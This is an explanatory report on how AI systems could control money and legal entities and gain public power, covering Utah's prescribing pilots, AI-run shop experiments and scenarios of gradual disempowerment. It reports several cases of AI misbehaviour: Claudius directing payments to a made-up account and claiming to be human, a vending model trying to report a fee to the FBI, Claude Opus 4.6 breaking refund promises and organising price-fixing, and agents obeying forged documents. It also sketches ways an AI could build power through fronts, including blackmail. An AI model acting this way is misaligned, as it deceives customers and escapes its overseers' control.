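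An AI system can control money without legally owning it. Anyone who has the private key to a wallet holding a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin can spend the money in it, and the network does not check whether the key holder is human. The wallet does not have to be registered with a government, and a bank cannot close it.

The closest thing to an example is Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, released on social media in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Admirers then created a cryptocurrency based on one of its jokes and sent it some of the coins, which at one point were worth more than $1 million on paper. But Ayrey managed the money in practice, because he kept control of the wallet, and he also reviewed what the chatbot posted.

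An AI that held its own cryptocurrency keys could pay other software and some online suppliers, but would find it harder to rent a shop or employ a cashier. If it held stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar, it would also be less independent than it seemed, because the issuers of the main ones can freeze them and do so when courts or police ask.

An organisation can be sued even if it has no legal form. In 2021 software developers turned the trading platform bZx into a DAO, and one of them told its users that this would make it "enforcement-proof". American regulators sued its successor, Ooki DAO, and in 2023 a federal judge in California treated it as an unincorporated association, fined it about $640,000 and ordered its website to close. In a separate case the same year, another judge allowed victims of a theft from bZx to argue that the holders of its tokens were partners,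 each personally liable for the losses. Both courts could point to people behind the software, but an AI with a wallet and no human associates would have no partners to sue and perhaps no address where legal papers could be served.

The other way to manage without a legal form is to use a front, a person who opens accounts and signs contracts in his own name on the AI's behalf. The front may not know that he is working for an AI. North Korea has used fronts for human workers. From 2020 to 2023 an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, kept dozens of company laptops in her house so that North Korean programmers could pose as Americans working from home. They got jobs at more than 300 American companies and earned about $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025, but it could not reach the programmers.

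An AI would find it harder than the North Koreans to stop a front from keeping its money. If Chapman had kept the money, the North Koreans might have found some way to punish her. An AI with no legal personhood can't sue a front who takes its savings, and the law would regard them as his anyway. It could pay him well, blackmail him or divide the money among many fronts, but each option has drawbacks. An AI that wanted to run a large business for many years would probably prefer a registered company if it could get one.

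### State laws against AI personhood

By 2024, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had passed laws that prevent an AI system from being a legal person. Legislators in several other states have since proposed similar laws.

Under Idaho's 2022 law, AI "shall not be granted personhood", and neither shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". North Dakota changed its definition of a person in 2023 to exclude much the same things. Utah's 2024 law forbids any government body to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and adds plants, land, the weather and astronomical objects to the list. The lists go beyond AI because the legislators were mostly thinking about environmental campaigns to give rights to rivers and lakes.

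These laws would stop a state agency or court from treating an AI system as a property owner, but they do little to block the routes above. In Bayern's scheme the LLC is the legal person, and it remains one however it makes its decisions. An A-corp is also a company, with human owners. Idaho's law would matter most to someone who wanted an AI to own shares or hold a bank account directly, which no state allows anyway.

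A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have gone further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. Such a rule would affect AI-run companies because it applies to the step at which the software gets control. But it would be hard to enforce against a human manager who followed an AI's advice on everything, and Ohio could apply it most easily to companies registered there.

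### What AI-run shops have done

The longest-running experiments come from Andon Labs, a small firm that tests AI agents, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their joint work, Project Vend, began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2025 with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. A Claude model called Claudius searched for suppliers, set prices and took requests from staff over a messaging system. Andon Labs' employees stocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee.

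Claudius ran the shop for about a month, and its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, partly because it bought a batch of novelty tungsten cubes and sold them for less than they cost. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and for a while told customers to pay into a made-up account. Around 1 April it began describing itself as human and promised to put on a blue blazer and deliver orders in person.

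In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London with better tools for tracking costs, and weekly losses largely stopped. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour Cash and the AI shopkeeper were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of a large order of onions until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

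A version in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* did worse, falling more than $1,000 into debt within about three weeks after giving away most of its stock, including a games console. One reporter produced forged documents in which the company's board appeared to suspend Seymour Cash's powers, and the agents accepted them. Staff in the office experiment had also persuaded Claudius that one of them had won an election to be its chief executive. Anthropic and Andon Labs had legal authority over these shops, but for a while anyone who could tell the agents a convincing story also had considerable control in practice.

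In April 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of choosing the goods and recruiting the staff, who are legally employees of Andon Labs. The same month it opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona and staffed by human baristas. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on setting up the café.

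Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine. In the first version, from February 2025, each model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But even good models sometimes failed, and one treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

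The second version lasts for a simulated year and also starts with $500. The best model in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ended with about $5,500. Three months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Some of Opus 4.6's profit came from promising customers refunds and not paying them, and in a version with several competing machines it organised a price-fixing agreement. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

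Models have improved quickly since these trials, so the losses are weak evidence of how a current one would do. The legal arrangements are more informative, since Claudius, Luna and Mona had no permissions of their own. Each acted on the authority of a company with human directors, which supplied the money and could have switched the agent off or stopped its payment card. Nobody has yet shown in public that an AI system can open and run a lawful shop when no human is willing to be its principal, and getting a lease and a bank account may be harder for it than ordering supplies.

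### The permissions compared

States have less direct control over access to computing than over the other permissions an AI-run business would need. Nobody needs a licence to rent an ordinary server, so a government that wanted to cut off the business's computing would usually have to go through the cloud-computing firm. The maker of a model can cut off a customer who uses it over the internet, but not once it has published the model for anyone to download. Arbel and colleagues mention that users have removed most of the safeguards from a version of one of OpenAI's published models.

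| Route | Registration | Bank account | Computing | Human signatory | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human owner, AI manager | Ordinary company | In the company's name, after checks on the people in control | Owner or company arranges it | Owner or director | Owner, at any time; the state can dissolve the company |
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Ordinary LLC, which may dissolve after 90 days without a member | Hard to keep once the founder leaves | LLC rents or owns it | Nobody inside; the LLC would have to hire someone | The state, the bank or the computing supplier |
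| LoPucki's algorithmic entity | Any jurisdiction that will accept it | Needs a front or a careless bank | Entity rents or owns it | Hired agent or front | Each state where it has registration or property |
| A-corp | Special register that names the human owner | Bank checks the digital certificate | A-corp rents or owns it | AI signs with its key; the human owner is on record | Owner, register or courts |
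| Argentina's DAO, as first drafted | Public register | Checks against money laundering apply | No special permission | Human representative | The courts, or the members under the company's own rules |
| No legal form | None | Crypto wallet or a front's account | Front's account, or a supplier that takes crypto | Front, if any | The front, the computing supplier or, for stablecoins, the issuer |

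## Which public powers do governments grant to AI systems?

Utah allows a few companies to use AI systems to authorise prescriptions, which state law otherwise reserves for licensed humans. This permission is probably the closest any AI system now has to a charter, because the state names the company, lists what its AI may do and sets an end date. The power is small, however, and belongs to the company rather than to the AI system. Albania appeared to go further when it called an AI system a minister, but the prime minister is still responsible for it.

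### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", each of which relaxes particular state rules for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. In medicine, that agency is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

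Doctronic, a New York startup, signed the first medical agreement in October 2025. Its AI can renew a prescription that a human has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or start a new drug. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that 190 drugs were eligible and that painkillers and injectables were among those excluded. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, the AI would send renewals itself and a doctor would review them soon afterwards. Eventually, a doctor would check only a random sample.

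Nolla Health's AI, which Utah approved in autumn 2026, can also start a treatment. It prescribes only drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, to adults whose acne is not severe. It uses photographs of the patient's face and some clinical details to choose from a set of treatments that doctors approved in advance. Bruce (2026) reported a starting price of $4.99 a month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

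For Nolla's first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week. These intervals come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The state's own description instead requires two doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly ones, covering at least a tenth of prescriptions. Before it can prescribe alone, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and miss none of the warning signs that should make it stop. If a patient later comes to serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription.

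### The agreements compared with a charter

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a prescription to a pharmacist. The licensing division also promises not to punish this as unlawful conduct. All three parties signed the agreement, although it is titled a draft. The table compares its main terms with those of Elizabeth I's charter.

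| | East India Company, 1600 | Doctronic, 2025 | Nolla Health, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named holder | The Company of London merchants | Doctronic, which can't transfer the permission without consent | Nolla Health |
| Listed powers | Monopoly of English trade with the East; laws for its own business and staff | Authorising renewals of listed drugs for Utah residents | Diagnosing milder acne and prescribing listed skin treatments |
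| Conditions | Its laws must stay within the limits of English law | Review by doctors, monthly reports, safety rules | The same, with its own limits on which patients it may treat |
| Duration | Fifteen years | Twelve months, with a possible extension | One year, to 5 October 2027 |
| Early ending | By the Crown, on two years' notice, if the trade did not profit the realm | By the AI office or the company, at any time, for any reason | By the AI office, at any time, for any reason |

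Utah kept much more control than Elizabeth I did. Its AI office does not have to give notice or prove harm, and it tells companies that they have "no property right or license in taking part". Utah has thus tried to rule out in advance the defence the East India Company used in 1783, when it appealed to its chartered rights. Utah has also avoided creating a monopoly, since it can sign similar agreements with competitors and has done so.

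Prescribing is also a very limited public power. It is a legal power, because a prescription changes what a pharmacist may lawfully hand over. But states already give it to thousands of private doctors, and nobody has to obey a prescription, whereas the East India Company could tax people and put them on trial.

It is less clear who answers for a bad prescription. The AI office says that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for doctors are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI handled. The named doctor therefore faces less risk of discipline than the office's statement suggests. A harmed patient can still sue the company, which the office requires to carry insurance or set aside its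 own money.

Utah can't waive federal law either. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and whether federal law lets anyone but a human prescribe. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the agency has signalled that it won't intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the agency's decision not to intervene, which it could reverse without cancelling any agreement.

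### The request to suspend Doctronic

In a letter of 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to use its power to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also wrote that renewing a prescription involves checking for side effects and deciding whether the drug still works.

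The board could only advise, and the state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They added that the AI office kept "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot".

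This was a reasonable answer at that stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. But the legislature told the office both to protect the public and to foster innovation, which may make it slow to cancel its best-known project.

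The state has since tightened the agreement. It removed the headache drug butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list. The AI was originally due to start sending renewals itself after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs now needs its own 250. The board has set up a working group that reviews new proposals. Doctronic's twelve months ran out in October 2026, but the pilot was still running under an agreement at the start of December, so the office appears to have extended it.

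### Advice, supply and decisions

An official who takes advice from an AI system does not legally delegate any power, because the official still makes the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as the estimate did not determine the sentence. A contractor who sells an AI system to a government department normally receives payment but no public powers, which remain with the department's officials.

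When a system's output takes legal effect without an official deciding anything, the law has to settle whose decision it was. Utah authorises a company to act through its AI. Australia's social security law instead lets computer programs make decisions and treats each one as if the head of the department had made it. Without a rule of this kind, the output may have no legal effect. A computer-generated letter from Australia's tax office seemed to let a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, settle his debt for a lump sum, but the office later demanded more interest. In 2018 the Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two votes to one because no official had decided to waive it.

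In both Utah and Australia, a company or an official holds the power and uses the AI system to exercise it. A government that wants to end the arrangement can deal with that company or person, which is easier than taking the power away from a program.

The line between advice and decision is hard to enforce, because an official can approve an AI's output without reading it. On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office published a draft law that addresses this problem in medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an AI system would count as assisting only if a licensed person evaluated "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient, and had authority to reject it. It would not be enough to check a sample, check afterwards, confirm that a form was complete, or let the output go ahead unless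 someone objected. Review by a doctor with too many outputs to judge each one properly would also fail the test.

Under this draft, the later stages of both pilots would lack meaningful review, so the companies would still need an agreement with the state. Anyone who controlled such a system could be sued for malpractice, including people with the "practical ability" to configure or disable it. The drafters evidently expected that the person with legal authority over an AI system might not be the one who could switch it off.

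### Albania's AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the Albanian government's website for public services. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the member of his new cabinet in charge of public procurement. He promised that it would rid public tenders of corruption and gradually take over decisions about them.

The legal step was much smaller. The president's decree gave Rama responsibility for creating and running a virtual minister, but did not appoint Diella as one. The constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, and software isn't. Procurement law still left public bodies to award their own contracts. When Rama presented Diella, it therefore seems to have had no legal power to decide tenders, and Rama was answerable for anything it did. Under the earlier distinction, Diella was an adviser, although it was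 called a minister.

Opposition members protested in parliament when the government played a video of Diella giving a speech. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors accused the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella of rigging tenders, and a court put them under house arrest. Early in 2026, the actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, went to court because she had agreed to portray the website's assistant, not a minister.

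The arrests are a better guide to the risks than the cabinet announcement. Even if Albania gave Diella real power over tenders, the people who maintained the system could still influence its recommendations, and companies seeking contracts would have good reason to bribe them.

### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

If a company's AI made binding decisions for a government, the company might gain public power. American courts limit the delegation of public power to private parties through the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. The justices objected partly because the people making the rules competed with those who had to obey them.

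The main current precedent is *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the US Supreme Court decided by six votes to three in June 2025. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas. A private non-profit company runs the fund and estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those estimates to set the charge. The Court upheld the arrangement because the non-profit works under the FCC's rules and the FCC makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, a federal agency could probably let a company's AI prepare its decisions, as long as the agency made the final decision.

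But the government's final approval can be a formality. Under the FCC's own rules, the company's estimates count as approved if the FCC does nothing for fourteen days. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, although a lower court had complained that approval was close to automatic. Utah's draft law would not count a doctor's silence as meaningful review of an acne prescription, which is a stricter standard than the Constitution seems to set for the FCC.

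Courts have disagreed about whether review after the event is enough. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Congress could not let a private horseracing authority enforce its own rules when a government agency reviewed its penalties only afterwards. Two other appeals courts upheld the same law. The Supreme Court told the first court to reconsider in light of the FCC decision. An AI that issued fines would raise the same issue, because it could issue thousands before anyone reviewed them.

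These cases concern Congress. States are bound by their own constitutions and by the federal guarantee of due process. Utah's pilots are unlikely to violate either on this ground, because prescribing is already a private profession. Germany has had a clearer rule for its own officials since 2017. A machine may issue an administrative decision without human involvement only if a law allows it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. An AI that weighed the merits of rival bids, as Rama wanted Diella to do, would presumably break that rule.

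### The Department of War and Anthropic

A supplier can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In July 2025 it had agreed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which also used its Claude models on classified networks. In January 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

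Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to exclude the company from military supply chains or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to cooperate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. On the 27th, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night.

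Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's ban and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second label, which the department had issued under another law, and scheduled a hearing for May. The department could therefore still exclude Anthropic from department contracts, while other agencies could resume using Claude.

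Both sides could leave because neither had received a power from the other. The department bought a service, and no general lost any authority when it stopped buying. But leaving harmed Anthropic, since the government did much more than end the contract. Anthropic's human managers made the decision to refuse. An AI-run supplier could do the same, and officials might then have only the AI to negotiate with.

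### When officials can no longer do without the AI

A state may keep the right to withdraw a power from an AI system long after it has lost the people who could do the work instead. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which people still vote and hold office but no longer have the expertise to challenge the AI systems that make the real decisions. In the paper's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a right to contest decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from any real government, so they illustrate the concern but don't show how likely it is.

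There is some direct evidence that skills fade. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so another change may explain the drop. Still, the drop appeared within months, much faster than we would expect from Sahoo's model.

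Reviewers may also find it safer to agree with an AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Of those whose story had no AI, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who knew this might approve an AI's output despite her doubts. Support for the patient fell to 48.8 per cent when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so publishing error rates might give reviewers more freedom to disagree.

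The Anthropic dispute is mixed evidence on whether a government can stop using an AI system it relies on. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Claude during strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's ban. CBS News then obtained a Pentagon memo that allowed 180 days for removing Claude and exemptions where no alternative existed. The Pentagon had therefore come to rely on Claude too much to stop using it at once. But it was still willing to switch, and other companies were eager to replace Anthropic. Switching would have been harder if there had been only one supplier.

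Utah could stop its pilots now with little disruption, because patients could go back to ordinary doctors. This may change if the pilots become permanent and clinics hire fewer people to handle renewals. The rule that sends everything back to human review after a serious incident would then fail because there would be too few reviewers. Utah's draft law would help a little by forbidding hospitals from requiring employees to use an AI tool, so some doctors could stay in practice without one.

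## How could AI-run entities gain power that nobody granted?

No AI-run entity now has power over an industry, a port or a government. The best-known AI-run businesses are a few small shops and a café that people own. So evidence about how such an entity might gain power has to come from companies that people run, together with arguments about what would change if AI systems ran them.

Human-run companies have gained power without a grant. George Goldie's company did so on the lower Niger before it had a charter, through purchases and exclusive contracts. An AI-run company could use the same methods, and it could also gain power because customers came to depend on it or because officials listened to it.

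### Ownership, contracts, dependence and influence

An owner has the right to keep other people out. A company with a warehouse can refuse to store a factory's goods, but this is not much of a threat while there are other warehouses nearby. If the company puts its profits into more warehouses every year, it may end up with all the ones the factory can reach, and the factory then has to accept its prices and opening hours. Each purchase is an ordinary one from a willing seller. An AI manager might keep reinvesting for longer than a human owner-manager would, because it doesn't retire or spend the profits on itself. Its shareholders may want dividends, though, which would slow it down.

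Contracts can turn a company's preferences into the rules of a trade. A shopkeeper who takes card payments agrees to the card networks' rules on refunds and disputed charges, which she had no part in writing. Each agreement binds only the people who signed it, all of whom had a reason to sign. But once nearly everyone in a trade has accepted the same terms, a newcomer has to accept them too. AI could speed this up, since one system can negotiate with thousands of customers at once. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) cites early studies in which more capable AI agents got significantly better results in negotiations. It warns that a rich company could buy a better agent, use it to win better terms, and spend the gains on an even better agent.

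A company also gains power when its customers can no longer leave. It can then raise its prices or ask for something else, such as their data. Customers often get into this position through decisions that seem to be only about saving money. For example, a hospital might close its laundry because a contractor is cheaper, but once it has sold the machines, it can't easily refuse the contractor's next offer.

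People could begin to lose the skills for a job before AI can do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, and employers have less reason to train them. By the time an AI system can do the work, few people may be left who could do it instead.

A company can influence officials by lobbying them, donating to their parties, threatening to leave the country or giving them advice they can't get elsewhere. The officials keep the legal power to decide, so the decision still looks like the government's own. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7 per cent of national income in 2024. They think global technology companies could deter strict regulation there just by threatening to relocate.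 They also list ways governments weaken companies and ways the two strengthen each other, so a powerful company does not always mean a weaker state.

### An AI-run firm at a port

An example with invented numbers shows how these things can combine. A port handles a million containers a year, and a new AI-run firm stores and delivers some of them for importers. The firm has human shareholders, but they leave every decision to the AI system and let it reinvest all the profits.

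| Year | Containers the firm handles | Spare room at rival depots | Containers with nowhere to go if the firm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 200,000 | None |
| 4 | 150,000 | 200,000 | None |
| 7 | 350,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 600,000 | 50,000 | 550,000 |

The firm makes $20 on each container. By the end of year 4 it has saved about $7 million, which it uses to buy the depot of a rival who wants to retire. Other rivals have lost customers and sell some of their land for housing.

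In year 4 the firm has 15 per cent of the traffic but no power over its customers, because they could all move to rivals if it doubled its prices. By year 7 it has 35 per cent, and if it stopped operating, its rivals could not handle a quarter of the port's containers. This shift depends as much on the rivals' spare capacity as on the firm's growth, so an official who watched only the firm's market share could easily miss the change.

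Meanwhile, the firm offers importers a 5 per cent discount if they sign up for three years and book through its software, and hundreds do. Lorry drivers then have to use the software too, because most of the jobs are there. Its standard terms pay drivers for waiting only after the first 90 minutes. This is now in effect the port's rule on waiting time, although the port authority never made one.

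In year 6 the authority cancels its own traffic survey, which cost $300,000 a year, because the firm supplies better figures for free. Two years later, residents complain about lorry noise, and the authority drafts a ban on deliveries after 10 pm. The firm forecasts that this would add three hours to the average delivery and mentions that it might move some business to another port. The firm may be honest, but officials no longer have the data to check its forecast. They start the ban at midnight instead. By year 10 they send the firm a draft of every new rule before showing it to anyone else, because this has saved them trouble in the past.

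The firm gained power over the port's rules so gradually that nobody could say which day it happened. No official broke the law or signed any power away, and the authority can still overrule the firm at any time. Doing so in year 4 would have done the authority little harm, but in year 10, a dispute that stopped the firm's work would leave about 1,500 containers a day on the quay.

A human-run firm could have done all of this, but its managers would probably live near the port and hear about the lorries from their neighbours, and the council could question them in public. An AI manager would have no neighbours, and it could run the same business in twenty other ports at once, so it could more easily carry out the threat to move traffic elsewhere.

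*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which people have permanently lost control only if they have no realistic way to get their influence back. Dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough. The port city does not meet that standard even in year 10. Its bargaining position is weak, but the city could improve it by paying for a public depot and putting up with congestion until the depot was finished.

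### SpaceX and structural power

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is run by humans but has reached a comparable position on a much larger scale. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) calculate in *Outsourcing the final frontier* that its share of all the mass launched into orbit rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025. Its share of American launches by mass was 94 per cent, even though NASA had tried to preserve competition.

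Rockets used to fly once and then fall into the sea. A reusable rocket is much cheaper per flight, but developing one pays off only if it flies often, and few customers wanted that many launches at the old prices. SpaceX became its own customer by building Starlink, an internet service that needs thousands of satellites and accounted for 72 per cent of the company's launches in 2025. Frequent launches lowered the cost of adding satellites, and Starlink's profits of about $4.4 billion helped pay for new technology. The average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $15,000 in the early 2000s to under $4,000 by 2025. A rival would now need both a reusable rocket and enough work to keep it flying.

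Marcuzzi and Terzi analyse SpaceX's position with a concept from the political economist Susan Strange. Strange distinguished relational power, which makes someone act against their own preferences, from structural power, which shapes the framework within which others, including states, must act. She found structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that SpaceX has it in all four, because armed forces rely on Starlink, other space businesses need its rockets, investors want its shares, and it learns things from every launch that its rivals don't know.

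In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. Musk threatened to retire the company's Dragon capsule, which would effectively have cut the American government off from the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat the same day. Each man could have done the other serious harm, so the government depended on SpaceX but was far from helpless.

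SpaceX also needs government permissions. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses its launches, and the Federal Communications Commission controls Starlink's use of radio frequencies in the United States. The government could withdraw these permissions, but it would then lose most of its own access to space. Permissions that a state can't revoke without seriously harming itself may turn out to be a more common problem than the missing charter.

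### The comparison with the East India companies

Marcuzzi and Terzi find five similarities between SpaceX and the English, Dutch and French East India companies. Each commercial business also served national strategy, worked where the law was unclear, came close to a monopoly, became entangled with its home government, and benefited from rivalry between states.

Financial ties can give a company influence over a state without bribes, though the English company used bribes too. When Parliament considered taking direct control of the company, nearly a quarter of members of Parliament held company stock, which would have lost much of its value. The company had also become so important to public finance that one writer expected its collapse to bring about "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire".

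A government competing with a rival state may knowingly let a company become too powerful. England chartered the East India Company partly to stop the Dutch from monopolising the spice trade. Similarly, the United States has little reason to restrain SpaceX while racing China to the Moon. If AI-run companies helped a country compete, its government might also let them become too powerful.

The comparison is weaker on how the companies governed. Marcuzzi and Terzi date the English East India Company's power to wage war to its charter of 1600, about sixty years too early. They accept that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but argue that this changes only what a company does with its position, not how it gains it. But the lack of inhabitants also affects how long the position lasts, because SpaceX's customers can leave when something better comes along, while taxpayers in Bengal had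 to keep paying the East India Company.

A better alternative may take a while to appear. SpaceX first landed an orbital rocket's booster in December 2015, and Blue Origin, an American rival, did so in November 2025. Marcuzzi and Terzi worry that SpaceX's practices could become the norm in the meantime. They concede that dominant positions can change hands. Portugal once had the sea route to Asia almost to itself but lost its lead to the Dutch.

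### *The Invisible Charter*

Another 2026 paper, *The Invisible Charter*, applies the East India comparison to the companies that develop the most advanced AI. It focuses on countries that use foreign AI models but cannot inspect them, refuse them or build their own. It argues that this technical reliance gives the supplier power to set norms, and that the country eventually loses "cognitive sovereignty", roughly its control over how its own institutions think. The paper calls this process the "Dependency Erosion Pipeline".

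Suppose an education ministry uses a foreign model to mark school essays. Teachers notice what kind of essay gets high marks and teach their pupils to write it. Then the supplier updates the model, and the standard of good writing changes across the country. This could happen without anyone at the supplier intending it or even knowing that the ministry was a customer.

That much is easy to believe, but the comparison is weaker on the step from setting norms to governing, because the East India Company took that step with an army. The ministry could change suppliers, or run a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. It would be in serious trouble only if it had also lost the people who knew how to mark essays. The title is a metaphor, since no state issued this charter and none can cancel it, so the ministry would need a practical way to leave its supplier.

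Both papers offer some evidence that a government can come to depend on a company without ever granting it power over the government. But the companies they study are run by people, so the papers don't show that an AI system could build such a company. Musk raised money, recruited engineers and negotiated with presidents in person, and some of this might be very difficult for an AI system.

But the government has leverage over Musk, such as the threat of prison, that it would not have over an AI manager. The human cases may therefore overstate how easily an AI-run entity could become powerful, and how easily a government could deal with one that did.

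### Why would institutions let this happen?

Kulveit and colleagues are less interested in any one company than in why governments and markets serve ordinary people at all. Voting and shopping are part of the answer. But they think it may matter even more that institutions cannot function without people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies need them as workers and customers.
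2. This gives people some leverage, even in countries where they have no vote.
3. AI could replace people in most of these roles, including as officials, police and soldiers.
4. Governments and companies would then have less reason to give people what they want.
5. People could therefore lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to take it from them.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of this income, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. Even a dictator has to consider that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse.

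The closest thing to historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. They need little from taxpayers, and many give their citizens little say in government. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that people who already have strong political institutions may be able to keep them after losing some economic leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that checks everything its AI does will be slower than one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals in the same way. They also doubt that one institution will reliably correct another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money but would rely on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies would also have the means and motive to lobby against the tax.

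This suggests that the port authority would not resist the firm very hard. Its officials want cheap deliveries and free data, and a neighbouring port would take the traffic if they refused, so they would have a sensible reason to give way at each stage.

### Would people still own the AI-run companies?

Tom Davidson, who researches AI and the concentration of power, replied to this argument in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). Davidson accepts that people's wages may disappear, but asks why AI systems would end up owning anything. If they earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't obviously change this, since a businesswoman who wants to beat her rivals can let an AI run her company unsupervised and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, these might stay low, because more computers would mean more AI workers competing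 for jobs. Governments could also tax whatever the systems earned.

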